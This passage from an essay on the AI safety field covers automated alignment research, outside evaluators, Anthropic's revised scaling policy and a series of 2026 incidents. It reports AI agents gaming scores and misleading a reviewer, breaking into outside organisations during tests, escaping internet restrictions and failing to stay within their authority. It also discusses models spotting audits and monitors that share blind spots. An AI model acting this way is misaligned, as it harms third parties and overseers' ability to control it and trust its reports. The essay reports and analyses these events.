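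The human researchers were at a large disadvantage, however, because they could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so random noise in the scores will have raised it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved safety and passed the check on general abilities. A researcher who had seen those results might have fixed the problem in an afternoon. Chen and colleagues say they don't regard this as a direct comparison.

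Anthropic's chart of the deception result also makes Claude's lead over humans look larger than it was. It shows Claude closing 85% of the gap and humans closing 20%, but the human figure is the average of six researchers' proposals. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

Cost is a more convincing advantage. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. On the four failures where an acceptable human idea had some success, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to beat it. Running five agents for that long cost about $170, plus the computing for their experiments, compared with $1,200 for one person's full eight hours.

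In another test, 30 runs started from a human researcher's idea and 30 started from the agents' own choice. The results were similar. All the agents had read the same published research, though, so this shows only that they did not need a person to tell them where to start.

Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This result is the most striking but also one of the least secure, because Sonnet was optimising for the same kind of Petri audit that then measured its success. Anthropic's full training also aims at much more than ten failures. Chen and Kirchner have ties to Anthropic, which sells Claude, though they report many of the study's weaknesses.

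The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of those 39, an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a better score by chance. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer. None of these became a reported method, but the monitor was another copy of Opus 4.8 and might share the agents' blind spots.

### If committed researchers are no longer scarce

Earlier in 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment had more promising ideas than people to pursue them. If AI agents can do much of that work for $4 an hour, recruiting another thousand committed researchers matters less for any problem with a good benchmark.

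Someone still has to decide what the benchmarks should measure. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have no benchmark to improve against when a failure is new, or too rare to have appeared in weaker models. People who worry about failures customers haven't noticed are the most likely to build those tests. Even if research gets cheaper, someone at the company also has to be willing to delay a product when a test goes badly.

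Automated research also makes computing power more important, and AI companies own most of it. They can use the same agents to make models more capable. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may then fall behind, because researchers get quick, clear feedback on capabilities, while the worst alignment failures may appear only during days-long tasks. Automated research therefore helps safety only if it improves alignment fast enough to keep up with capabilities.

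### Outside evaluators and government institutes

Safety researchers have also built organisations to test other people's models. The best-known independent one, METR, began as a project of Christiano's Alignment Research Center. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation do similar work for their governments, and Christiano became head of safety at the American centre.

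These bodies find things the public would probably not learn otherwise. The British institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, with its safeguards against hacking switched off. In a simulation, the model attacked targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). OpenAI released Astra to customers anyway, with the safeguards on. That may have been reasonable, but the decision was OpenAI's because the institute cannot stop a release.

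Governments might well have set up testing bodies after ChatGPT even without an AI safety community, as they have for drugs and aircraft. The community probably had more influence on what those bodies tested for, since few other people had spent years thinking about how to measure whether an AI system would deceive its developers or escape their control. Bioethicists similarly changed the content of the outside rules on medicine more than the chance that such rules would exist.

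In 2023 Anthropic published a voluntary policy that set out which safeguards it would need before building more dangerous models, and other companies wrote their own. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* credits these policies with providing a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. This is some of the best evidence that the AI safety community changed an institution, because the laws apply to companies whose leaders never shared the community's fears. The laws have not been tested in an emergency, so it is unclear whether they will prevent a catastrophe.

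### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic made a promise that was harder to keep, which was to pause development if its models were about to reach a dangerous level of ability and the company lacked adequate safeguards. This was close to what Cotra had hoped for, a plan that a company wrote down before it needed one.

Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) relies instead on published plans and risk reports, and provides for outside reviewers.

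Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that promises to pause dangerous development made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports. The company also blamed a political climate that favoured economic growth over safety, according to Firstpost.

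The argument may be correct, but Anthropic could just as easily have made it in 2023, when it already had competitors that no federal law required to be careful. Since then, the amount Anthropic might lose by pausing had changed. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks Anthropic has given up on firm commitments, although he respects it for admitting this instead of quietly breaking the promise later.

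Outside pressure clearly influenced this decision. The founders had left OpenAI partly over safety, and there is no sign they had stopped caring about it. Their commitment to safety was compatible with both making the promise and dropping it, because they could believe that staying in the race was safer.

### The incidents and pauses of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a test of their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

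Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests that went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Companies run tests like these partly to find dangerous abilities before anyone is hurt, but in both cases the testing itself caused the harm.

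Several decisions to slow down followed.

| Date of announcement or report | Decision | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face |
| 31 August | Anthropic says it has halted external hacking tests and paused riskier training for several weeks | Its models' three break-ins |
| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses training and other work with tools on its most capable models | An agent's escape from internet restrictions |
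| 28 September | OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authority |

Incidents best explain the timing of the pauses. Each pause came within weeks of an incident, and some pauses covered the kind of work that had gone wrong. Reports differ on which incidents caused OpenAI's September pause. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) links the pause to an agent that got past internet restrictions on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026) links it to earlier incidents that summer.

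Outside pressure was also growing. The letter "Pacing the Frontier" came out in July, the same month as the attack, so the dates alone can't show how much each influenced the August pause. By mid-September OpenAI also faced a Senate inquiry into the break-in. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for external evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, but neither company promised to slow down alone.

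Commitment is harder to detect. Leaders who already feared losing control of AI were probably quicker to treat a break-in as a warning about the technology and not just a security bug. But a company can postpone a product that might embarrass or endanger it even if its founders don't fear AI. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Meta delayed a model over safety and security concerns even though Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry had no need to slow down.

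The pauses also varied in how much OpenAI gave up. The August one lasted two weeks, and OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. Shelving GPT-6.1 was a larger sacrifice and is the best example of safety work changing a decision. OpenAI gave up a planned release because the model did badly on tests of whether it would stay within its authority, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). By contrast, Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on the 16th, and OpenAI did not find until the 20th that its own agents had probably been responsible.

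### The argument from motivation

Some people find the size and sincerity of this effort reassuring. The best version of their argument depends on how effort responds to danger, not on how many people work on safety today.

Almost nobody wants an AI catastrophe. The executives who build AI would die in the same disaster as everyone else, so they have a reason to prevent it. A disease has no such motive, and in an arms race each side wants an advantage over the other. As the danger from AI becomes easier to see, more people should want to prevent it and be willing to give up more to do so. Early failures will probably be small enough to survive, and each will bring in more money, researchers and political support. By the time AI can cause a catastrophe, the effort to prevent one should be much larger than it is now.

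Recent events partly support this. Safety funding roughly tripled in a year. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and $10 million to help the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman bring leading mathematicians into AI safety. It approved Tsimerman's grant 12 days after first talking to him. OpenAI gave up a product release, which few people would have predicted a year earlier.

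The argument is stronger than one that only counts devoted people, because it gives a reason to expect effort to grow when needed. It still depends on the extra effort being enough and arriving in time, and on people noticing the danger while they can still respond.

### Whether more effort would be enough

Nobody knows how hard alignment is, but Cotton-Barratt's log-uniform model, in which every factor of ten in difficulty is equally likely, gives a rough idea of what growth in the field might achieve. Technical researchers had put in roughly 3,000 researcher-years by the end of 2025, if their number grew by about 21% a year to reach 600 that year. Another three years with 1,000 researchers would double that total. If the problem needs between 3,000 and 10 million researcher-years, that doubling would give about a 9% chance of success. If the upper limit were only 100,000, the chance would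 be about 20%.

Both limits are invented, and the model assumes that a solution exists. But growth that looks dramatic from inside the field may change the odds only modestly. Automated researchers could make a much bigger difference. If they increased total effort a hundredfold, the first of those estimates would rise from 9% to 57%. The 57% depends on an agent's work being equal to a person's, and so far the evidence for that comes from problems with good benchmarks. The increase would also come more from AI's abilities than from the number of people who want AI to be safe.

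AI safety researchers may also have little time. Coefficient Giving thinks AI that transforms society could arrive within the next few years, and says money is worth more now than in two years because organisations need time to hire and plan. If most people join only when the danger is obvious, much of their effort will come when it is least useful. The families behind cystic fibrosis research, by contrast, could keep trying for more than half a century. Their failures were terrible for individual patients, but other people could continue the work.

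As in the example with 1,000 problems, outsiders should also take the size of the community as a sign that alignment may be too hard for ordinary product development to solve.

### Rivals and weak feedback

A catastrophe could happen even if nobody wanted one, because a company may think its model is safe or fear a rival more than an accident. If ten developers each had a 95% chance of handling a dangerous system safely, and one failure were enough to cause a disaster, the chance that all ten succeeded would be only about 60%. That calculation treats their risks as independent, which they would not be, and careful developers might protect the world from careless ones. Even so, the average level of concern matters less than the conduct of the least careful developer. Anthropic used this point to justify dropping its pledge.

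A 1939 plan to keep fission research secret failed because one laboratory in Paris refused to join. AI safety is harder in some ways, because a slowdown has to last for years while computing power keeps getting cheaper for anyone outside the agreement.

AI safety researchers also get poor feedback on whether they are succeeding. Huntington's families could enrol in a trial large enough to show that the drug tominersen was not helping. No equivalent trial exists for an AI system that might behave well until it has the opportunity to take control. A model may pass an audit because it is safe, because the audit missed something, or because it recognised that it was being audited. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made larger models more likely to notice an evaluation, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

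The incidents of 2026 gave developers unusually clear feedback because the agents broke into real organisations and left records. Developers learned that they had failed to isolate the agents, but they could learn much less about failures that no victim would report. If early failures are obvious, developers will improve whatever failed and may become more confident about the rest without good reason.

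### Insularity

When feedback is weak, a community depends more on criticism from people who don't share its assumptions. Eight of McLean's 17 interviewees thought AI safety was too insular. Some wanted more contact with universities, social scientists, or people who work on AI's present harms. Four thought many members deferred too readily to a few leaders, and three said the community was too close to the AI companies.

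Transformer reports that many AI safety researchers live near one another in the San Francisco Bay Area or London, and often share employers, friends and funders. They publish much of their work on their own forums because journals and conferences are too slow for them. This can lead to detailed discussion, but most of the people who check the work already accept its starting points. Some researchers compare studies of "scheming" AI models with ape language research from 50 years ago, when scientists who badly wanted apes to talk read too much into the apes' behavior. Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy trials raises the same worry.

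Commercial pressure can bias the evidence in the opposite direction. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company demanded much less support for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its dangers. An outsider therefore has to allow for both safety researchers who may see danger too readily and companies that would rather not publish evidence of it, and has no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

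The concentration of funding adds to the problem. Coefficient Giving provides more than half of the money that Manifund lists for 2026 and is also Transformer's main funder, as Transformer discloses. As a precaution, Coefficient by default gives its shares in the AI companies it invests in to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it supports. Other funders have grown too, but the people who evaluate their grants sometimes come from the same circle. The evaluators for Lightcone Commons, a new fund that Habryka announced in July, include Habryka, Yudkowsky and Ngo. However, they disagree with one another, and Ngo is one of the community's harshest critics.

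Automated research could preserve this narrowness. When Chen and colleagues asked agents to reduce flattery, 98% of the methods they proposed were versions of one published technique. Two further runs accepted only ideas that another model judged to be new. The winning methods scored at least as well on the benchmarks, but on Petri the new method did much better for power seeking and worse for flattery. Agents can evidently search more widely when told to, but someone has to notice that the usual approach may be wrong and check whether the alternative is better.
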